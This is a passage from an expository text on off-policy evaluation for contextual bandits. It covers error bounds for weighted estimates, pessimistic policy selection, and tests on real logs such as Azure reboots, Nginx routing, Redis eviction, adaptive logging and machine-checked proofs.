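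$$\hat V_\lambda - V \;\le\; \frac{L}{\lambda n}, \qquad V - \hat V_\lambda \;\le\; \lambda S_\lambda + \frac{L}{\lambda n}$$

With λ = √(L/(nS)), the smoothed estimate is at most √(SL/n) above the true value and at most twice that below it. For the 100,000 students, these bounds are 0.043 and 0.086. Subtracting 0.043 from the smoothed estimate gives a safe lower limit for the policy's value, and with probability 95% that limit is at most 0.13 below the true value. With truncation, the corresponding limit is at most 0.147 below.

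The smoothed estimate with λ = 2γ is never lower than the one from implicit exploration, by the chain of inequalities, and the two have the same bound on overestimates. Sakhi and colleagues conclude that smoothing always gives the better lower limit, and that its advantage is largest for short logs and randomised policies. The proof requires non-negative rewards, so it doesn't extend to the doubly robust estimate.

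Metelli and colleagues propose another smooth correction, which replaces w with w/(1 − λ + λw). It pulls every weight towards 1 and keeps it below 1/λ. With the best λ, their error bound is 3.05√(S ln(1/δ)/n) in each direction, which is larger than the bound for truncation. Unlike the truncated estimate, the corrected estimate changes smoothly with the policy, which helps a learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. When S is unknown, they choose λ by solving an equation that contains the second moment of the corrected weights in the log. Choosing λ this way raises the constant to 3.46, and the guarantee holds only for sufficiently long logs and requires a finite third moment of the weights.

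### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The self-normalised estimate uses the sum of the weights in place of n:

$$\hat V_{SN}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The self-normalized estimate always lies between 0 and 1. For the log of six visits in the first section, it is 7.5/8.75 = 0.86, while the plain estimate was 1.25. If every student in the course passes, it is exactly 1 for any log. It is biased, though the bias disappears as the log grows. Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to it because every term depends on all the weights.

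Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, get around this with an inequality of the Efron–Stein type. Such inequalities limit the fluctuation of a quantity by measuring how much it changes when one of its independent inputs is drawn afresh. Here the input is the action in one record, and the possible change depends on that record's share of the total weight. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x ≥ 2, the result is

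$$V \;\ge\; B\,\big(\hat V_{SN} - \epsilon_{SN}\big) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

The term ε_SN is the sum of the squared shares, the factor B (at most 1) corrects for the bias, and the square root accounts for the random mix of visitors. The site can compute ε_SN and B by simulation, keeping the logged contexts while repeatedly drawing new actions from the logging policy and recomputing the weights. The simulation doesn't use any rewards.

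The theorem covers only problems in which exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This suits classification, where each item has one correct label, but not a news site, where a visitor might click on several articles or none. The interval is also wide, even when the new policy is the same as the old one and all weights are 1. For 10,000 records at 95% confidence, the lower limit is then 0.094 below the estimate, compared with 0.014 using Hoeffding's inequality.

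### An error bound that grows with the weights in the log

The generalised empirical Bernstein inequality of Jin and colleagues leaves the weights as they are and makes the error bound depend on them. It applies to deterministic policies. The error is at most a complexity factor β times the largest of three quantities:

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_{i:\,a_i=\pi(x_i)}\frac{1}{\mu_i^2}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\mu_i}\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \frac1n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\mu_i^3}\Big)^{1/4}$$

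Here μ_i is the logging probability of the action the policy would have taken in the i-th context. The sum on the left includes only records in which the logged action matches the policy's choice. If one of these records has a huge weight w, the estimate jumps by up to w/n, and the error bound jumps too, because the expression on the left is at least w/n. The middle expression uses every record, so it is large when some μ_i are tiny, even if the corresponding actions never appear in the log. The expression on the right bounds how much the left one fluctuates and is usually smaller than the middle one.

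This bound doesn't require a minimum logging probability for any policy. But β is at least 10√(2(d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ))), where d is the Natarajan dimension and K the number of actions. For d = 1, ten articles picked uniformly, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, β is about 63 and the error bound is 2.0, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 22 million records. A truncated estimate with a union bound is far more precise for a finite list of policies, but Jin and colleagues' result also covers infinite classes and logs whose policy changed in response to earlier outcomes.

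### Choosing the policy with the highest lower limit

As the previous section explained, choosing the policy with the highest lower limit gives a better guarantee than choosing the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ℓ(π) is a lower limit for each policy's value, and all the limits hold at once. If the site picks the policy π̂ with the highest limit, then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \ell(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \ell(\pi^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*)-\ell(\pi^*)$$

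One option is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value, which researchers call pessimism. If the bounds hold, the loss is at most the gap between the best policy's value and the lower bound on that value. Jiang and Xie describe the improvement as a change from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage.

Suppose a site shows its usual article on half of all visits and one of 500 others, picked uniformly at random, on the other half. One candidate policy always shows the usual article, on which 50% of visitors click. Another 999 candidates each independently pick one of the other articles for every visitor, and 30% of visitors click. In a log of 10,000 visits, each of these 999 has on average only three clicks on visits where the site showed the article it would have picked, and each such click adds 0.1 to its estimate. In about 98% of logs, at least one of them has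 an estimate of 0.9 or more, so the site would choose a worse policy if it chose the one with the highest estimate.

The lower limits prevent this. With a union bound over all 1,000 candidates, Bernstein's inequality gives an error of 0.066 for the usual article and 1.8 for each of the others. A rare-article policy could win only with an estimate above about 2.2, which would take more than 20 matching clicks. The loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.10. Of this, 0.066 is the gap between the usual article's estimate and its lower limit, and 0.038 allows for that estimate being too low, which requires only a single-policy bound.

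Jin and colleagues extend the argument to logs that cover the best policy badly. The chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most the smallest value, over all policies in the class, of a policy's own shortfall plus twice its error bound. If some well-covered policy is nearly as good as the best one, the site is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy. It can't expect to discover a much better policy among actions it has rarely tried. Jiang and Xie contrast this with learning from live experiments, where the usual advice is to be optimistic about uncertain actions to learn about them.

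With implicit exploration or logarithmic smoothing, there is no need to calculate a separate lower limit for each policy. If every policy uses the same γ or λ, each lower limit is the policy's modified estimate minus the same number, so the policy with the highest modified estimate also has the highest lower limit. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* calls this implicit pessimism, because the correction to the weights already contains the penalty. For logarithmic smoothing, Sakhi and colleagues bound the loss by λS_λ(π*) + 2L/(λn), which again depends only on how well the log covers the best policy.

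### The best possible guarantee

Suppose we know only that the logging policy takes the best policy's actions with probability at least p* in every context. For deterministic policies and average rewards, choosing the policy with the highest lower limit then gives a loss of order √(d/(np*)), apart from logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this order for every problem of this kind.

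In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) extend both the guarantee and the lower bound to other goals, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. They estimate the whole distribution of rewards under each policy and find the same dependence on n, d and p* as for averages. But the lower bound is about 0.03√(d/(np*)), while the guarantee has a constant of at least 45 and extra logarithmic factors. The lower bound also concerns the distance between two reward distributions. To turn this into a bound on losses, Wan and colleagues assume that the best policy's distribution is at least as good as any other at every reward level. This always holds for clicks, but with graded rewards a policy can have the highest average and still produce more very low rewards than another.

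Lower bounds of this kind don't prove that pessimism is the only good approach. Gabbianelli and colleagues cite a 2021 result on problems with a single context, where choosing the highest estimate, the highest lower limit or the highest upper limit is each optimal in the usual worst-case sense. The results don't conflict, because Jin and colleagues and Wan and colleagues consider only problems in which the log covers the best policy well. If the log may hardly cover the best policy, every method has a bad worst case, and pessimism has no advantage.

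Wan and colleagues also deal with policies that sometimes choose an action the log could never contain. Jin and colleagues give such a policy a lower limit of minus infinity, even if it chooses such an action for only one visitor in the log. Wan and colleagues instead add the share of such visitors to the error bound, so choosing unavailable actions for 1% of visitors raises the bound by only 0.01. Truncation, implicit exploration and smoothing have the same advantage for average rewards, although Wan and colleagues present it as an advantage of estimating the whole distribution. An action that never appears in the log adds nothing to the estimate, and since rewards are never negative, the lower limit is still valid.

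## Do the guarantees hold on real logs?

We can test an error bound only if we know the policy's true value, which logs rarely contain. In the best documented case from a production system, the true value came from a log of decisions made without any randomness. When a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud stops responding, a controller chooses how many minutes to wait before rebooting it. In 2017 Azure always waited the maximum ten minutes, so its log also shows what would have happened after any shorter wait.

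Lecuyer and colleagues trained a policy to choose a wait of one to nine minutes from a machine's hardware and failure history. They simulated a randomised log by picking one waiting time at random for each record and hiding the outcomes of the others. They did this 1,000 times and compared each importance-sampling estimate with the true value. With 3,500 records, the median error was 8% of the true value and the 95th percentile was below 20%.

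If the nine waiting times were equally likely, p_min was 1/9, and Bernstein's inequality for one policy with δ = 0.05 bounds the error at 0.141 when rewards run from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't report the policy's value on this scale. An error of 0.141 is 20% of a value of 0.7, so the guarantee was looser than the simulation results unless the true value was above 0.7.

Lecuyer and colleagues say that the errors follow the trend in their plot of the theoretical formula. They can only mean the shape of the curve, since the plot is for a million policies and logs of up to 3.5 million records. The plot's caption gives δ as 0.01 and the text gives 0.05, but the choice changes the error by less than 5%. The constant C, which the paper doesn't specify, matters more. The simulations redrew only which outcomes were visible, so they didn't test how much the estimate would vary with a different set of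 machines.

### Bounds compared on classification data

Most other tests use classification data sets and hide the outcome of every label but one, as Dudík and colleagues did. The reward is 1 for the correct label, and researchers know every correct label, so they can calculate any policy's value exactly.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested this in 2021 on artificial data, using 10,000 records with an effective sample size of 655. They computed four lower limits on a policy's value, including their own self-normalised one, for 100 fresh logs at each failure probability δ. None of the limits exceeded the true value. If a limit failed 5% of the time, the chance of no failure in 100 logs would be 0.6%, so these limits were safe but far from tight. A fifth method, whose guarantee holds only as the log length approaches infinity, came very close to the true value on average but failed more often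 than δ when δ was small.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also used each method to choose among three candidate policies, one nearly perfect and two trained on logged data. On eight real data sets, the policies chosen by the self-normalised limit earned 0.90 or 0.91 on average. Those chosen by the doubly robust estimate alone earned between 0.21 and 0.91, depending on the data set. On two of the data sets every limit was useless at δ = 0.01, so they raised δ to 0.05 there.

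Sakhi and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024. They measured how far each guaranteed value fell below the true value, as a percentage of the true value, so 100% means the guarantee was 0. The widths in the table are for a data set of chess positions with 18 possible labels. The last two columns come from a different experiment, with 110 trials on 11 data sets, in which each method chose among four policies, including the logging policy.

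| Method | Shortfall, 256 records | Shortfall, 2,048 records | Shortfall, 16,384 records | Chose the best policy | Chose a policy worse than the logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 16% | 3.5% | 86 | 0 |
| Implicit exploration | 37% | 17% | 4.1% | 80 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein, truncated weights | 92% | 44% | 14% | 10 | 0 |
| Self-normalised limit | 100% | 65% | 26% | 0 | 0 |
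| Importance sampling, no bound | – | – | – | 75 | 11 |
| Self-normalised estimate, no bound | – | – | – | 85 | 10 |

Choosing a policy by its estimated value alone found the best one about as often as choosing by the tightest bound, but it made things worse about one time in ten. Choosing by a bound never made things worse in any trial, though the two loosest bounds achieved this by almost never choosing the best policy.

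The empirical Bernstein bound is wide mainly because of its range term. In the chess test, the guarantee at 16,384 records was 0.11 below the policy's value of about 0.8. The range term accounts for 0.067 of that gap if δ was 0.05 and the weights were capped at √n, which the description of the settings appears to mean.

The self-normalised limit did best in the test by Kuzborskij and colleagues, who proposed it, and worst in this one, probably partly because the candidate policies differed. A policy identical to the logging policy has weights of 1 and hence the narrowest interval, so a method with wide intervals tends to select it. Kuzborskij and colleagues didn't include the logging policy among their three candidates. Sakhi and colleagues also added noise, so that a wrong label sometimes earned a reward, which breaks an assumption of the self-normalised theorem.

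The average shortfall for logarithmic smoothing also differed between data sets, at 6% on the largest (28,056 examples) and 57% on the smallest (336).

When Sakhi and colleagues used their bound to train policies instead of choosing among finished ones, the new policies closed 37% of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect one, compared with the 26% that the bound guaranteed.

In 2023, Gabbianelli and colleagues tested implicit exploration by training policies on simulated logs for recognising 26 letters. The 20 logging policies ranged from nearly uniform to nearly deterministic. The test did not measure the widths of the error bounds. Implicit exploration and truncation worked well for most settings of their parameter. An older method, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights over all actions, was very sensitive to its penalty factor. Some logging probabilities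 were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so even a factor of 10⁻²⁰ produces an adjustment of 10⁸⁰ for one record, although no reward exceeds 1.

All these classification tests satisfy the assumptions because the researchers drew the actions themselves from known probabilities. We can use them to measure how loose the bounds are when the theory applies, but not to check whether it applies to a given system. The following cases show how the assumptions can fail.

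### Decisions that change later contexts

Lecuyer and colleagues also tried the method on Nginx, a program that distributes web requests over servers. They set up two servers that each slowed down as they got more open connections, and server 2 was slower than server 1 by a constant. They had Nginx route requests at random, then used the log to estimate the average response time of four policies before running each one live.

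| Policy | Estimate from the log | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
| Fewest open connections | 0.36 s | 0.38 s |
| Always server 1 | 0.31 s | 0.70 s |
| Learned from the log | 0.32 s | 0.35 s |

The policy that sends all traffic to server 1 had the best estimate but performed worst of the four, because the full traffic overloads that server. Random routing had sent it about half the traffic, so the log records its response times only at that load. No bound in the earlier sections covers this, and a longer log would just make the wrong estimate more precise. The estimates for the other three policies were much more accurate, and the learned policy beat the usual rule of choosing the server with the fewest connections.

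The usual fix treats a whole run of decisions as one action and multiplies the weights, as in the online course with 100 steps. But random routing almost never produces the runs needed for the estimate. With two servers, 20 requests in a row all go to server 1 about once in a million runs, and such a run would have a weight of about a million for a policy that always uses server 1.

Lecuyer and colleagues suggest randomising the share of traffic that each server gets over the next several requests. Suppose a load balancer redraws the split every 1,000 requests, choosing uniformly among ten possible splits. If the effects of one block end before the next begins, each block is a valid record. A million requests then give only 1,000 records, and the error bound for one policy is 0.28, compared with 0.009 if each request were an independent record with ten actions.

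Their test on Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, failed for a different reason. When memory is full, Redis has to evict an item. The ideal measure of success is the share of later requests served from memory, but that depends on many decisions together, so they scored each eviction by how long it took for the evicted item to be requested again. In their workload, large items were requested twice as often as small ones but took four times the space.

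The policy learned from the log kept the large items and had a hit rate of 48.7%, against 48.5% for random eviction. A hand-written rule that divided an item's request frequency by its size reached 58.9%. A perfect estimate of the substitute reward wouldn't have helped, because the substitute ignores the space an item takes from others.

### Actions the log never tried

Companies have a reason to stop randomising, because algorithms can perform well without it. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) used more than 500 data sets to compare algorithms that learn while making decisions. The best overall was a method that tries only actions that might be the best, given the data so far. A close second was a greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the best predicted outcome and never explores on purpose. However, Bietti and colleagues warn that logs from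 these methods are unfit for later off-policy experiments.

A greedy system takes its chosen action with probability 1, so an estimate from its log leaves out every visit on which the new policy would choose a different action. The interval around the estimate would still be narrow, since no weight exceeds 1.

Keeping a small share of random choices repairs this but loses some clicks. With ten actions, a site that randomises 10% of visits has p_min = 0.01 and needs about 300,000 records for an error of 0.05 on one policy. If it randomises only 2%, it needs 1.5 million. Randomising the smaller share loses fewer clicks per visit but has to continue for longer, so the same accuracy takes about 30,000 random visits either way.

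In medicine, more randomisation may not be possible. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead add artificial treatment histories from a generative model to the real ones. They estimate a policy's average value from the artificial histories, then use the reweighted real ones to correct the model's bias, much as the doubly robust estimate does. They report that their intervals covered the true values in several simulators and on hospital records, where earlier methods for using artificial data did not. The theory assumes known logging probabilities, which they had to estimate in some experiments. Their guarantees are also weaker than Bernstein's, because they hold either for long logs or up to a small extra error.

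### Logging that adapts to earlier data

Many systems change their logging policy as clicks come in, so the records are not independent and plain averages of them are biased. Suppose half of all visitors click on article A. A site shows A to its first visitor, and to the second only if the first one clicked. In half of all logs, A has one showing and a click rate of 0. In the other half, it has two showings and an average click rate of 0.75. The recorded click rate therefore averages 0.375 instead of 0.5.

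Importance weighting avoids this bias if the site still draws each action at random and records the probability it used at that moment, μ_t(a|x). As long as the next visitor doesn't depend on earlier decisions, the next weighted reward still has mean V(π) given everything that happened before. Its variance, σ_t², may depend on the past but is still at most 1/p_min.

The proof of Bernstein's inequality used independence at one point, to replace the average of a product with the product of the averages. To avoid that step, let D_t be the deviation of record t from V(π) and b the largest weight, and define

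$$M_n = \exp\!\Big(\lambda\sum_{t=1}^n D_t \;-\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2(1-\lambda b/3)}\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t^2\Big)$$

Each new record multiplies M by a factor whose average, given the past, is at most 1. This is the bound on the exponential moment from the earlier proof, applied to one record at a time. The average of M_n is therefore at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the inequality that David Freedman published in 1975:

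$$\Pr\Big(\hat V-V\ge\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t^2\le v\Big)\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2v+2b\varepsilon/3}\Big)$$

If the limit v is 1/p_min, the result is identical to Bernstein's, so every sample size in the earlier tables also applies to adaptive logs. The union bound still works, but v must be fixed in advance.

Adaptive logging weakens the guarantees mainly because the logging probabilities usually shrink. For example, a site might choose uniformly among ten articles for 5,000 visits, then favour whichever article did best and show each of the others with probability 0.01 for another 5,000. The variance limit is 10 in the first half and 100 in the second, or 55 on average, and Freedman's inequality gives an error bound of 0.21 at δ = 0.05. The first 5,000 records alone give 0.124, so the extra data make the guarantee worse. Weighting each record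 by the inverse of its variance limit lowers the bound for the whole log to 0.118.

Gabbianelli and colleagues describe extending implicit exploration to adaptive logs as very simple. The coverage ratio in their bound becomes an average over all the logging policies the site used.

### Checking the result more than once

A bound for a fixed n doesn't hold if an analyst checks the estimate every day and stops when it looks good enough, because the failure probability δ covers only one look. If errors follow a bell curve and the analyst computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced times, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is 19%. With 100 looks, it is 37%. Bernstein's interval is wider, so it takes longer to miss, but any interval whose width shrinks as 1/√n is certain to miss eventually if the analyst keeps looking.

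If the analyst plans ten looks at the data, a union bound with failure probability δ/10 for each look is enough. The error bound at 10,000 records with σ² = b = 10 then rises from 0.087 to 0.112. For an unlimited number of looks, we need a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value.

The quantity M_n from Freedman's inequality provides one. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a positive quantity that starts at 1 and never increases on average has at most a probability of δ/2 of ever reaching 2/δ. Markov's inequality limits this probability only at a single n. With σ² as the limit on every record's variance, the following therefore holds for all n at once, in both directions:

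$$|\hat V_n - V| \;\le\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\lambda n}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2(1-\lambda b/3)}$$

The fixed-n bound used the same expression with the best λ for that n. Now we need one λ for every n. If we choose the best one for 10,000 records, the error there is still 0.087, so being able to look at other times doesn't loosen the bound at that point. At 1,000 records, though, the error is 0.48 instead of the fixed-n bound's 0.28, and at 100,000 it is 0.047 instead of 0.027. It never falls below 0.043, however many records we collect.

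The intervals keep shrinking if we use a new λ each time the log doubles and divide δ among the periods, with shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. For an analyst who starts looking at 1,000 records, the error at 10,000 is then 0.118. Ville's inequality is also why the betting intervals described earlier allow repeated looks.

### Missing or wrong probabilities

If a log records a probability of 0.10 for an action that the system really took with probability 0.08, every weight for that action is 20% too small. The estimate for a policy that always takes this action is then 20% too low, however long the log is. The average weight can reveal the mistake, because it would be about 0.8 instead of 1, a gap of seven standard errors with 10,000 records.

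Some systems have no probability to record. In online advertising, several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules together determine which ad a user sees. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, estimates the missing weights by training a classifier to tell which policy a given pair of user and ad came from. The ratio of the classifier's outputs for the new and old policies estimates how much more often the new policy would produce that pair.

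The test used production traffic and five candidate policies, each of which had served a share of real users, so the true click rates were known. The results are averages over 50 random subsamples.

| Method | Chose the best of five | Average error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with estimated ratios | 24% | 4.1% |
| Reward model | 36% | 14.1% |
| Reward model trained on reweighted data | 40% | 11.6% |
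| Doubly robust, with the reweighted model | 44% | 2.0% |

A random choice would be right 20% of the time. Importance sampling estimated the values fairly well but ranked the policies hardly better than chance, since the candidates were nearly tied. The reweighted reward model put its top policy only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average, and the order of the two reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The reward models had larger errors but ranked better, probably because their errors were similar for all the candidates.

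Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should be tested live. In their simulations, where the candidates differed more, importance sampling picked the best policy in 60% to 71% of trials, and the doubly robust method picked it in 90% to 99%.

They also prove an error bound that includes the cold-start mass, the share of a new policy's choices for which the log has little or no data. More records don't reduce this term. They propose trusting an offline choice if twice the largest cold-start mass is below the loss that the company will accept. In their simulations, the average cold-start mass was 12% even when the policies overlapped well, so the rule would permit an offline choice only for a company willing to lose 0.24 clicks per impression. The average loss in those trials was below 0.003 for every method they compared, so the rule is safe but would send almost every choice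 to a live test.

### Drift

If rewards change during the log, Bernstein's inequality still holds, but only for the policy's average value over the logging period. Lecuyer and colleagues mention that a typical live experiment at Bing lasts two weeks, which averages out daily and weekly cycles. A steady trend is harder to handle because older records reflect different conditions.

Suppose a site logs 10,000 visits a day with p_min = 0.1, and a policy's value moves by up to 0.005 a day in one direction. We want to estimate its value on the last day. One day of data gives an error bound of 0.087. A week gives 0.048, of which 0.015 is for the drift. A month gives 0.088, about the same as one day. The best log length here is about a week, but finding it requires a limit on the rate of drift, and we can't get a limit on future drift from the log.

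Comparing policies is easier than estimating their values. If a holiday raises every policy's click rate by the same amount, the policies' ranking stays the same. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend repeatedly collecting data and updating the policy as conditions change.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Proofs can also be wrong. Kuzborskij and colleagues later corrected a mistake in the bias part of their proof of the self-normalised bound. Their experimental results stayed the same, so testing had not revealed the mistake.

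Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) guard against such mistakes in *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* by using HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof. They prove that the importance-sampling estimate is unbiased and that Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid one-sided limit on a policy's value. The proof covers sequences of decisions in which earlier actions affect later situations, such as a day of insulin doses before three meals. It also covers policies that mix continuous and discrete choices, which earlier proofs on paper had not covered. For example, if a policy adds random noise with a maximum size to a doctor's formula, the dose can fall anywhere in a range, with a positive probability of landing exactly on either end.

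The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality rather than Bernstein's, though Yeager and colleagues say that other inequalities could replace it. The theorem assumes that the new policy never takes an action the old one could not have taken, that the weighted rewards are bounded, and that the histories are independent. Each history may come from a different logging policy, but these policies can't depend on earlier results, so the theorem excludes adaptive logs. It would cover the load balancer only if each block of requests were a separate history that didn't affect the next.

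HOL4 can't check whether a real log meets these conditions or whether the recorded probabilities are correct. Yeager and colleagues also have not proved that the software computing the estimate follows the mathematics, which they leave to future work.
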